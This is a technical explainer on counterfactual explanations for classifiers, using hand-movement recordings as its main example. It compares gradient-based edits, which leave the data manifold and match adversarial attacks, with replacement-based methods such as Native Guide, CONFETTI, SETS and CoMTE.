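# Gradient-based and replacement-based counterfactual explanations: reaching another class versus staying plausible

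## Counterfactual explanations, the data manifold and the two families of generator

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that would have led a classifier to a different answer. (A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes.) In the usual example, a bank's system turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that the same applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions. A person can understand such an explanation, use it to contest the decision or act on it next time, without knowing anything about the millions of variables inside the algorithm.

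A recording of a moving hand is a harder case than a loan application because it contains thousands of numbers rather than a handful. In *Discriminating Free Hand Movements*, Reichert, Klemm and colleagues (2022) recorded 34 healthy people doing six movement tasks in an exoskeleton glove. In one task, participants touched the thumb to each of the other fingertips in turn, stretching the fingers out after every touch. In another, they picked up clothes pegs, pinching each one between the thumb and a different finger, and moved them across a board. The glove has four rotation sensors per finger and takes 100 readings a second. The sensors measure finger joint angles only indirectly, because hands differ in shape and the glove never sits in quite the same place.

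In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) cut these recordings into 1.5-second windows and trained classifiers to tell the movements apart. Each window holds 150 readings from each of 20 joints, or 3,000 numbers in total. Suppose a classifier labels one window "touching fingertips". How would the movement have to differ for the label to be "opening a clothes peg"?

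### Validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility

For each window, the classifier computes a score for each class, usually a probability between 0 and 1. Zaidi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for every pair of movements, so this one only distinguishes fingertips from pegs. A typical fingertip window might score 0.03 for "clothes peg". The decision boundary is the set of all possible windows that score exactly 0.5, and the counterfactual must lie on the other side of it. The target class is the class the edit is meant to reach, in this case the clothes peg.

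An edited window is valid if the classifier assigns it to the target class, which in this experiment means a peg score above 0.5. Over many windows, validity is the share of attempts that succeed. This requirement is weak because it depends only on the classifier's output, so even a burst of static would be a valid counterfactual if it scored above 0.5.

A counterfactual also has to resemble the original. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, defines it as an instance that changes the decision and differs minimally from the input. He deliberately leaves "minimally" open, because it can mean two things. Proximity is how close the counterfactual stays to the original, and sparsity is how few features, time steps or regions the edit changes. The two can rank edits in opposite order. For example, one edit might bend a single joint by one extra degree throughout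 a window of 150 readings, while another shifts a single reading by 150 degrees. Both edits have a Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute changes) of 150 from the original. The Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is about 12 for the first edit and 150 for the second, so the first is closer to the original by that measure. The second is far sparser, because it changes one reading instead of 150.

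A finger also cannot do this in a hundredth of a second. Partly for this sort of reason, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020) argue in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* that a sparse edit to a time series should change one continuous stretch rather than scattered points.

Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data, usually that of the target class. A plausible edited window could pass for another recording of somebody opening a peg. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) found that claims of plausibility in the literature rested on three different ideas: closeness to the original input, fit with the data distribution, and resemblance to a typical member of the target class. They then asked people to produce their own counterfactuals for images that a classifier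 had got wrong. People made larger edits than necessary, which brought the image nearer to a typical example of the other class. The study used simple images (handwritten digits and doodles), so it is uncertain whether the same holds for traces of joint angles. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a small edit is a plausible one.

Plausibility also differs from faithfulness, which is how well a counterfactual reflects what the classifier has learned, whether or not the result is realistic. A jagged, impossible trace that changes the classifier's prediction from "fingertips" to "peg" may accurately reflect what the classifier has learned but be useless as a depiction of a hand.

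### The data manifold

Most combinations of joint angles never occur. If each of the 20 joints had only three positions (straight, half bent and fully bent), there would already be about 3.5 billion combinations. Real hands use a tiny fraction of these because fingers do not move independently. *Primary Motor Cortex Neurons during Individuated Finger and Wrist Movements* notes that several fingers move at once in virtually all human hand movements, including typing and piano playing, and even when people try to move just one. *Candidates for Synergies* found that six patterns of joint movement accounted for 95% of the variance across 100 hand postures. A joint's angle also changes little from one reading to the next, so most sequences of 150 possible postures are not possible movements.

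Geometrically, each window is a single point in a space with 3,000 axes, because it is a list of 3,000 numbers. Real recordings gather near a thin surface with far fewer dimensions rather than filling the space, because not every combination of numbers can occur. In the same way, a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. Machine-learning researchers call the surface near the recordings the data manifold. An edit is on-manifold if the edited window stays near this surface and off-manifold if it does not.

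From any point on the surface there are two sorts of direction. Tangent directions run along it: the same movement with a slightly wider grip, or slightly slower. Normal directions point away from it, for instance when one joint of the ring finger trembles at 50 cycles a second while the rest of the hand moves smoothly. Any small edit $\delta$ splits into a part of each kind,

$$\delta = \delta_T + \delta_N ,$$

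and if the surface has $k$ dimensions in a space of $n$, there are $k$ independent tangent directions and $n-k$ normal ones. A step in a random direction has, on average, only $k/n$ of its squared length along the surface. With $n = 3{,}000$ and, purely for illustration, $k = 50$, that is one sixtieth. Nearly all of a blind step goes off the manifold. (No serious generator steps blindly, and where the classifier's slope points is a separate matter.)

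This picture is idealised. Sensor noise gives the surface some thickness, and because the surface curves, a long enough step in a tangent direction also leaves it. An edited window can lie on the surface and still be implausible in the stricter sense. All six movements lie on the manifold of hand recordings, so the window can look like a real hand doing something other than opening a peg. Whether real recordings vary continuously between any two classes or leave a gap is also an open question.

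A diagram in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) shows how the data manifold affects the search for a counterfactual. Two paths lead from one data point across the decision boundary, and both reach valid end points. The longer path follows the manifold. The shorter one ends closer to the original point but outside the manifold, at a combination of features unlike anything in the training data. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) points out that advice that ignores the manifold may take a loan applicant out of the range of real cases without making them a better candidate for the loan.

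### Two sources for an edit

The two end points in that diagram correspond to two searches, which *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) writes side by side. Let $M(x')$ be the score for the target class and $S$ the set of real examples. The closest counterfactual of all is

$$\arg\min_{x' \in \mathbb{R}^d} \|x - x'\|_p \quad \text{such that } M(x') > 0.5 ,$$

where $p = 1$ gives Manhattan distance and $p = 2$ Euclidean distance. The closest counterfactual among real examples solves the same problem with $x' \in S$ in place of $x' \in \mathbb{R}^d$. Since every real example is also a point in the full space, the real one can never be nearer than the other, and it may be a great deal further away. Researchers call it the nearest unlike neighbour: the real example closest to the input among those of another class.

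Gradient-based generators search the full space. For a hand window, the derivative of the classifier's score with respect to the input consists of 3,000 numbers, one per reading. Each number is the rate at which the peg score would rise if that reading increased slightly. The generator shifts the readings to raise the peg score, recomputes the derivative and repeats until the label changes. It doesn't need any other recording of a hand.

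This family goes back to Wachter and colleagues. They observed that training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce an error, and that the same machinery can hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Their objective is

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x') ,$$

where $f(x')$ is the classifier's output, $y'$ the output wanted and $d$ a distance. The first term pulls the input towards the target class and the second holds it near the original. In practice they solved for $x'$ again and again while raising $\lambda$, until the output was close enough to $y'$. Methods of this kind are still "extremely popular", according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), as long as the classifier has a derivative to follow.

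Wachter and colleagues also anticipated this problem. Their procedure is nearly the same as the one for making adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people barely notice but that flip a classifier's label. They suspected that the altered images lie just outside the space of real ones, and they warned that a counterfactual should come from a possible world, which matters at least as much as being close to the original input.

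Replacement-based generators take their material from real examples, an idea older than the gradient method. In their study of misclassified images, Delaney and colleagues recount that the earliest methods returned the nearest unlike neighbour, which works only if the dataset contains a close one. Wachter introduced synthetic counterfactuals to address this lack of coverage, but they carried the risk of unrealistic inputs. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (2020) returned to real cases to avoid that risk, and searched 20 classic datasets for pairs from different classes that differed in no more than two features.

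Methods began to borrow pieces of a neighbour, rather than return it whole, when they were applied to images. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, thought that optimising pixels directly was unlikely to give anything people could interpret. They took a second image that the network already assigned to the target class, and replaced the network's features for some regions of the first image with features from regions of the second. For example, to explain why a bird was a crested auklet and not a red-faced cormorant, their method picked out the beak. Swapping in the whole second image would always change the label but explain nothing, so they looked for the fewest swaps that changed it.

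Native Guide, by Delaney, Greene and Keane, works similarly for time series. Applied to the hand, it would find the peg recording nearest to the fingertip window, copy over the short stretch that most influences the classifier's output, and lengthen that stretch until the label flipped. In the worst case, the stretch grows to cover the entire window and the method returns the neighbour itself. *NICE* (2021) does the equivalent for tabular data, copying features from the nearest unlike neighbour into the input one at a time.

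Surveys divide the methods in other ways. Guidotti uses four categories, and *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024), which adopts them, notes that this taxonomy is only one of many. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, use six for time series alone. Zaidi and colleagues do sort by the source of the edit, but they place M-CELS among the methods that perturb the input directly, while Schlegel and Seidl group it with those that draw on real instances.

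*M-CELS* (2024) can reasonably be placed in either family. It takes its new values from a nearest unlike neighbour, but it learns where to put them by minimising a loss that includes the classifier's score for the target class. Goyal and colleagues also had a version that chose its swaps by gradient descent, and on bird photographs it reached the same solution as an exhaustive search in about 80% of cases. A method can therefore belong to one family by where its new values come from and to the other by how it decides where to use them.

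### The question of reach

A real peg recording used whole is about as plausible as a counterfactual can be, and it is valid whenever the classifier labels it correctly. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) calls drawing a counterfactual from a library of observed examples the most reliable way to get both properties. But the recording may be far from the fingertip window it is supposed to explain. Replacement methods therefore usually work under an edit budget, a limit on how much of the input they may change, which can cause them to fail. A boundary is rigid if most attempted edits fail to cross it and porous if most succeed.

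Zaidi and colleagues found that their gradient-based generators reached almost any class by leaving the data manifold, while their replacement-based generators stayed on it but failed at the rigid boundaries. In Guidotti's benchmark of many explainers on several datasets, methods that used real feature values offered the best compromises, though no method had all the desirable properties at once, which suggests a milder tension. Neither result settles whether a method that reaches every class must leave the manifold and one that stays on it must fail, or whether this is true only when the edit must also be small.

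## Gradient-based edits and why they leave the data manifold

A gradient-based generator moves an input in the direction that raises the target class's score fastest. This direction usually leads off the data manifold, where edits become implausible, because the training examples lie on the manifold and barely constrain the score away from it.

### The search, step by step

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write the objective of Wachter and colleagues as

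$$\arg\min_{x'}\; (f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x') ,$$

where $s$ is the score to reach (the $y'$ of the original formula). Here $\lambda$ multiplies the distance and not the score term, so the search has to lower it instead of raising it.

The score can be a probability $p$, but Pawelczyk and colleagues use the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5. A fingertip window with a 0.03 probability of being "clothes peg" has a logit of about −3.5, and the target logit is 0.

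1. Fix the classifier's weights and choose a starting value for $x'$ (the original input, or random numbers).
2. Run $x'$ through the classifier and compute the objective.
3. Compute the derivative of the objective with respect to $x'$. If $d$ is the squared Euclidean distance, this is $2(f(x')-s)\nabla f(x') + 2\lambda(x'-x)$, where $\nabla f(x')$, the gradient, is the derivative of the score alone.
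4. Subtract a small multiple of this derivative from $x'$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $x'$ settles. If the score is close enough to $s$, stop. If not, lower $\lambda$ and carry on.

Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, and found that any optimiser able to train the classifier worked about equally well. The search can get stuck in a local optimum, so they ran it from several random starting values and kept the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

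The loop can end at impossible inputs, as Wachter and colleagues' first experiment showed. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for input changes that would bring each prediction to the average. The dataset records race as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed the grade average instead. One student's average went from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4.

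Dividing each feature's change by its spread in the data brought the grades back into a normal range. Such fixes work well with three features, because an impossible grade average like 8.4 is easy to spot. They help less with a hand recording, where all 3,000 readings can be within their normal ranges even though the movement is impossible.

### The smallest edit for a linear score

Suppose the score is linear, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per feature. The gradient is then $w$ everywhere. An edit $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, so any part of the edit at right angles to $w$ adds length without changing the score. The shortest edit therefore runs along $w$ and is just long enough to close the gap:

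$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

Its length is $|s - f(x)|/\|w\|$, so a steeper slope means a shorter edit.

For example, take two features, with all the data on the line $x_2 = 0$. One class sits around $x_1 = -2$ and the other around $x_1 = 2$. The score is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the boundary is at 0, which separates the classes perfectly. The input $(-2, 0)$ scores −2. With $w = (1, 3)$ and $\|w\|^2 = 10$, the smallest edit is

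$$\delta = \tfrac{2}{10}\,(1, 3) = (0.2,\ 0.6) .$$

This edit has a length of 0.63 and ends at $(-1.8, 0.6)$, which is 0.6 off the line. An edit that stayed on the line would have to reach $(0, 0)$, a distance of 2. The shorter edit is valid, but it hardly moves the input towards the other class. The point on the line closest to its endpoint is $(-1.8, 0)$, well inside the original class.

The weight of 3 on $x_2$ is the value it had before training. Training adjusts a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value, and $x_2$ was 0 in every example, so its weight never changed. With a weight of −3, the model would classify every real input as it does now, but the edit would go to $(-1.8, -0.6)$ instead.

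Shrinking this weight has a less obvious effect on the edit:

| Weight on $x_2$ | Smallest edit | Length | Distance of end point from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1/3 | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.90 | 0.6 |
| 0 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

Reducing the weight from 3 to 1 makes the edit longer and moves its endpoint further from the line. The endpoint gets closer to the line than the original 0.6 only when the weight falls below 1/3. A classifier that is less sensitive off the manifold therefore does not always produce counterfactuals closer to the manifold.

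Many neural networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network of such neurons has a constant gradient within each of many small regions. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) extends the formula to these networks. If the whole edit fits within one region, its length must be about the score divided by the length of the gradient.

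### The same end point as an adversarial attack

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when the counterfactual search gives the same result as each of two standard adversarial attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. DeepFool jumps to where the boundary would be if the score were linear, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the distance from the original plus $c$ times a loss that falls to zero once the label has changed.

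For a linear score, all three methods move the input along $w$ and differ only in how far they go:

- DeepFool's edit is $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|^2$, which is the smallest edit above with $s = 0$.
- The Carlini-Wagner edit is $c\,w$, which is the same if $c = (s-f(x))/\|w\|^2$.
- The counterfactual search gives $(s-f(x))\,w/(\lambda + \|w\|^2)$, which approaches the same point as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero.

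(Pawelczyk and colleagues give a specific value of $\lambda$ at which the match is exact, but their derivation drops a factor of $1/\lambda$. The match holds only in the limit.)

They also compared the methods on real data about income, bail and credit. For each input, they ranked the features by how each method had changed them and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order. With neural network classifiers, the counterfactual search and DeepFool scored 0.97 on the bail data and 0.93 on the income data. Another counterfactual method, which searches within a learned model of the data, agreed with DeepFool much less (0.65 and 0.63).

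So plain gradient search produces nearly the same edits as an adversarial attack, both in theory and on ordinary tabular data. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether such an edit can still count as an explanation, but leave the question open.

### Weights that training leaves unchanged

The line example has only one direction in which the data never vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version for networks with many inputs and many such directions. Their network is

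$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x) ,$$

with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons. Neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights $w_i$ and a single output weight $u_i$, and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the label. All the training data lie in a flat subspace with $d - \ell$ dimensions, so $\ell$ is the number of independent directions at right angles to the data. Before training, each entry of $w_i$ is a random number with variance $1/d$, and each $u_i$ is either $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random. Gradient descent then trains the input weights and leaves the output weights fixed.

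Every update to $w_i$ is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by some number. Since the training inputs have no component orthogonal to the subspace, neither do the updates. Training therefore leaves the orthogonal part of each $w_i$ at its random initial value.

This noise becomes part of the classifier's slope. At a real input $x_0$, the gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons, meaning those with a positive input. Let $k$ be the number of active neurons (not the dimension of the manifold, as it was earlier). Each of the $\ell$ orthogonal entries of the gradient adds up $k$ random terms with variance $1/(md)$, so the squared length of the orthogonal part should be about $k\ell/(md)$. The theorem guarantees at least half of that. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$,

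$$\left\| \text{orthogonal part of } \nabla N(x_0) \right\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} .$$

The bound depends on $k/m$, the share of neurons that are active, and $\ell/d$, the share of directions orthogonal to the data. The slope leading away from the data gets steeper as the data occupy fewer dimensions.

To get a sense of scale, take the hand window's 3,000 inputs, suppose again that the data have 50 dimensions, and let half the neurons be active. The orthogonal slope is then at least 0.5. If it held steady, closing a logit gap of 3.5 would take an orthogonal edit of length 7 at most. With readings of typical size 1, the whole window has a length of about 55, and an edit of 7 spread evenly comes to about 0.13 per reading. (Real hand recordings do not lie in a flat subspace, so this is only an illustration.)

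A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a nearby crossing, because the slope may change along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which says that an orthogonal edit $z$ exists that flips the label and has a length of at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\,\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}} ,$$

where $k'$ counts only the active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to the current label. One direction works for every input with the same label, and only the size of the edit varies.

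This theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for the hand window allows only about eight hidden neurons, far fewer than networks used in practice have. Melamed and colleagues call this a technical limitation of their proof, and their bound on the gradient does not require it. The theorem's edit also does not follow the gradient, because it combines the weights of all the neurons, while the gradient includes only the active ones. They could not rule out that moving along the gradient would activate other neurons and cancel the effect. The theorem therefore shows that a small orthogonal crossing exists, but not that a gradient search will find it.

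Their experiments used three-layer networks trained on two datasets, one of random points on a sphere and one of handwritten digits compressed to 32 dimensions. They ran gradient attacks on 200 points within the data subspace, orthogonal to it, and without restriction. When they made the first layer's initial weights smaller, the orthogonal and unrestricted attacks had to move points further to change the label, while the attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. This suggests that the unrestricted attacks had depended on weights left over from random initialization.

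The theory predicts this effect. If the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the orthogonal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$, so halving $\beta$ halves this bound. L2 regularisation also reduces the orthogonal gradient, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With step size $\eta$ and regularisation strength $\rho$, it multiplies the orthogonal weights by $(1-\eta\rho)^T$ over $T$ steps. For example, if $\eta\rho$ is 0.00001, 100,000 steps shrink these weights to 37% of their initial size. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of decay for networks with many layers but no ReLUs.

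Melamed and colleagues assume that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, and they leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Real data meet this assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. The other directions account for the remaining 5%, so training also adjusts the weights along them slightly.

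*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) explains this case differently. Wing size separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have larger wings than a hummingbird, so a good classifier also needs a feature that varies less, such as the presence of a beak. Training fits low-variance features slowly and ends with a boundary too close to the data. In this explanation, the slope off the manifold is a partly learned signal, whereas Melamed and colleagues attribute it to leftover noise. Both explanations could be true of the same network in different directions.

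There is also evidence that training aligns the gradient more closely with the data manifold. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that what a network's later layers learn lies in the span of the activations they received, apart from a random initial component. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the derivatives with respect to hidden activations became more aligned with the manifold of those activations during training. This is consistent with Melamed and colleagues' result, because training can add a gradient component along the data manifold without removing existing components in other directions. Measurements are needed to determine which is larger in a trained network.

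### How much of the slope lies along the manifold

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured it by projecting the gradient $g$ onto the tangent directions and comparing lengths:

$$\text{tangent share} = \frac{\|\text{proj}_T\, g\|}{\|g\|} .$$

The share is 1 when the gradient runs entirely along the manifold and 0 when the gradient is perpendicular to it. For a random direction, the share is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold and $d$ is the number of inputs. In the line example, the share is $0.2/0.63$, or 0.32.

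To a first approximation, an edit that stays plausible by moving only in tangent directions has to be $1/\text{share}$ times as long as an unrestricted one to change the score by the same amount. In the line example, that is 3.2 times as long, which matches the lengths of 2 and 0.63.

The measurement requires knowing where the manifold is, and nobody knows this for real images, so Bordt and colleagues made their own dataset. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, on handwritten digits. They then used the reconstructing half to generate new digits from 10 numbers each. The dataset, MNIST32, lies on a known 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A random direction would score about 0.1 on this measurement.

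On MNIST32, the gradients of a normally trained network had an average tangent share of 0.31. The average was 0.68 after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Keeping an edit on the manifold would therefore make it roughly 3.2 times as long for the first network and 1.5 times as long for the second.

The normal network was more than 99% accurate, so accuracy does not guarantee alignment. Bordt and colleagues also proved this by constructing a problem that a classifier solves without error, even though its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold for almost half the inputs. In their MNIST32 experiments, the tangent share started at the random level, rose quickly early in training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. It did not fall in this way under adversarial training.

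Enlarging the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the tangent shares. The manifold kept its 10 dimensions, so the random baseline also dropped, to 0.012. On CIFAR-10, the gradients shown to people in a user study had an average tangent share of 0.27, compared with about 0.22 for a random direction.

Newer measurements on faces are no more encouraging. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, found tangent shares of about 0.15 and 0.18 in two normally trained face classifiers, barely above random. They then retrained the classifiers with an extra reward for alignment, which worked but reduced accuracy:

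| Tangent share | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.175 (normal training) | 96.53 |
| 0.253 | 94.92 |
| 0.339 | 93.75 |
| 0.406 | 91.80 |

These shares are not directly comparable with those for MNIST32, because Peng and colleagues had to estimate the manifold with an autoencoder trained on other images. An error in that estimate could make a gradient look less aligned with the manifold than it is. In both studies, however, normal training left most of the gradient pointing off the manifold.

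Adversarial training helps by making a classifier less sensitive to noise off the data manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proved in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, for small amounts of noise, a gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the classifier is insensitive to noise off it. Off-manifold sensitivity shrinks because robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally, while the ordinary part of the training loss rewards it only along the manifold, where it helps to tell real examples apart.

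Srinivas and colleagues also point out that even an ideal classifier, built from perfect knowledge of how each class is distributed, is undefined off the manifold because every class has probability zero there. A network therefore has no correct answer to learn in this region. After normal training, its score there depends on chance and the network's architecture, and the gradient search follows whatever slope results.

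### Why nearly any class is within reach

The length of an unrestricted edit depends on the gap in score and the slope, and very little on how far apart the real classes are. If the two classes in the line example were at −20 and 20 instead of −2 and 2, their scores after training would not be ten times larger, because the usual loss is almost flat once an example is well on the right side of the boundary. Melamed and colleagues use this to argue that training effectively stops at moderate scores.

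If training again stopped at scores of −2 and 2, the weight on $x_1$ would be 0.1 and the weight on $x_2$ would still be 3. The smallest edit from $(-20, 0)$ would be about $(0.02, 0.67)$, with a length of 0.67, while an edit that stayed on the line would have a length of 20. Moving the classes ten times further apart makes the plausible edit ten times longer but lengthens the gradient edit by only about 5%.

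With more than two classes, each class has its own leftover weights in the directions orthogonal to the data. If those weights are random and there are at least as many orthogonal directions as classes, the weight vectors are almost certainly linearly independent. Then, for any chosen class, some orthogonal edit raises that class's score and leaves the others unchanged. This result is exact for a linear classifier and only suggestive for a deep network, but it explains why a search could reach a class that no real example comes near.

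Measurements on deep networks support the same conclusion. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image, they found the shortest edit that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and stayed short in most directions in between. In the normally trained network, the edits became noticeable only after the fiftieth direction.

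Several classes lay on the other side of these boundaries. But the search stopped at whichever of the nine wrong classes was easiest to reach, so the experiment does not show that all of them were close. Paiton and colleagues also did not measure whether the edits left the data manifold, although a change too small to notice can hardly turn a picture of a deer into a realistic picture of a horse.

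In these networks, adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter, which made edits longer. It did not reduce the range of classes that edits could reach. For eight of the ten original classes, the mix of nearby classes became more even and matched similarity of meaning less closely.

### What can still stop the search

Gradient searches do sometimes fail, usually because of the way the search is set up and not because the target class is far away.

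One cause is a gradient near zero. If $f$ is a probability instead of a logit, its gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is about 0.03 when the probability is 0.03, which is workable, but about a billionth when the probability is one in a billion, so the input barely moves. Using the logit avoids this. A ReLU network can also be flat in places. In a two-layer network, the gradient is zero wherever no hidden neuron is active, and restarting from another point may help.

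A limit on the number of steps can end the search too early. Adam typically changes each feature by at most about the step size per step. With a step size of 0.001 and a limit of 100 steps, no reading in a hand window could change by much more than 0.1. The illustrative edit above needed changes of up to 0.13 per reading, so this search could stop just short of the boundary.

Limits on each feature's range can also stop an edit from reaching another class. In a second experiment on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues kept every variable within the range seen in the training data. Paiton and colleagues counted a crossing only if every pixel stayed within its permitted range, and in the normally trained network as few as 40% of their randomly sampled directions met this condition. A gradient search handles such limits better than a straight-line search because it can change direction when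 one feature reaches its limit and keep adjusting the others.

Finally, the distance penalty can stop the edit before it reaches the target. For a linear score, the search closes only a fraction $\|w\|^2/(\lambda + \|w\|^2)$ of the gap between the current score and the target. In the original line example, with a target of 0, the edit stops halfway, at a score of −1, when $\lambda = 10$. It reaches −0.18 when $\lambda = 1$, and no positive $\lambda$ gets it to 0. The usual remedy is to set the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of 1, the edit crosses the boundary whenever $\lambda$ is below 5.

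## Replacement-based edits and when they can fail

A replacement-based generator copies pieces of a real example, which the classifier already assigns to the target class, into the input until the input's label changes. If there is no limit on copying, the generator can always reach the target class, because it can copy the whole example. Failures therefore come from a limit on how much the generator may copy, a missing example or pattern, or a mixture that the classifier scores differently from its parts.

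### Replacing a stretch of time

Native Guide, the method of Delaney and colleagues, copies a growing stretch of the nearest unlike neighbour into the input until the label changes. To choose the stretch, it weights each time step of the neighbour by how much that step contributed to the neighbour's classification. For some neural networks, a class activation map supplies these weights directly. Native Guide then copies the stretch with the largest total weight to the same time steps of the input.

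In one example, a classifier distinguishes Arabica from Robusta coffee by its infrared spectrum. Native Guide replaced a part of the spectrum that reflects caffeine content, which is lower in Arabica.

In tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.native_guide*, the stretch starts at one time step and grows by one at a time, up to the full series. The program searches for the best position again at each length, so the stretch can move as well as grow. It stops at any label other than the original one, so with more than two classes, the edit can end in a class that is neither the input's nor the neighbour's.

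Copying a whole stretch often changes more than necessary. *TriShGAN* (2025) criticises replacement methods for this, because they replace fixed stretches across all channels or exchange entire channels. (A channel is one of several series recorded together, such as one joint of the hand.) *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues, 2025) introduces CONFETTI, which adds a trimming stage. CONFETTI begins much like Native Guide, with a stretch of two time steps that it lengthens until the target class's probability reaches a chosen threshold. Within that stretch, a genetic algorithm recombines and mutates a population of candidate edits, each of which takes every value from either the input or the neighbour. The algorithm favours candidates with a high target probability, few changes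 and a short distance from the input. CONFETTI repeats this search with shorter stretches. On seven datasets, with balanced settings, the final edits changed about 15% of the values.

SETS, introduced by Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi (2022) in *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series*, uses shapelets, which are short patterns that recur in a dataset and help distinguish its classes. It keeps only the shapelets that occur in a single class. To move an input from class A to class B, SETS edits one channel at a time. It first overwrites each class A shapelet with the values of the nearest class B example at the same time steps, then inserts class B shapelets at the times when they usually occur. It checks the label as it goes, and if no single channel is enough, it tries combinations of channels.

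SETS was tested on a classifier that predicts the strongest solar flare of the next 12 hours from magnetic measurements of the sun. In one case, inserting a single shapelet into one channel changed the prediction from an M-class flare to the more powerful X class. On average, SETS had to change 2.62 channels.

### Replacing channels or image regions

CoMTE copies entire channels. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, developed it mainly for monitoring supercomputers, where one sample can contain 839 channels. They call the example that supplies the replacements a distractor. With $m$ channels, the edited sample is

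$$x' = (I_m - A)\,x + A\,x_{\text{dist}} ,$$

where $I_m$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each channel to copy and a 0 for each channel to keep. The best $A$ minimises

$$(1 - f_c(x'))^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1 ,$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of the target class and $\|A\|_1$ is the number of channels copied. In practice they use a more lenient version,

$$\left((\tau - f_c(x'))^+\right)^2 + \lambda\,(\|A\|_1 - \delta)^+ ,$$

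in which $z^+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They set $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 3$, so the loss is zero for any edit that reaches a probability of 0.95 with at most three channels.

Ates and colleagues proved that finding the best set of channels is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. They use two approximations:

- The greedy search tries each remaining channel on its own, keeps the one that raises the target probability most, and repeats until the probability reaches 0.95. With 839 channels, this can take up to $839 + 838 + \dots + 1$, or about 352,000, runs of the classifier.
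- Hill climbing starts from a random set of channels, makes random changes and keeps those that do not increase the loss. If it finds no useful swap, CoMTE falls back on the greedy search.

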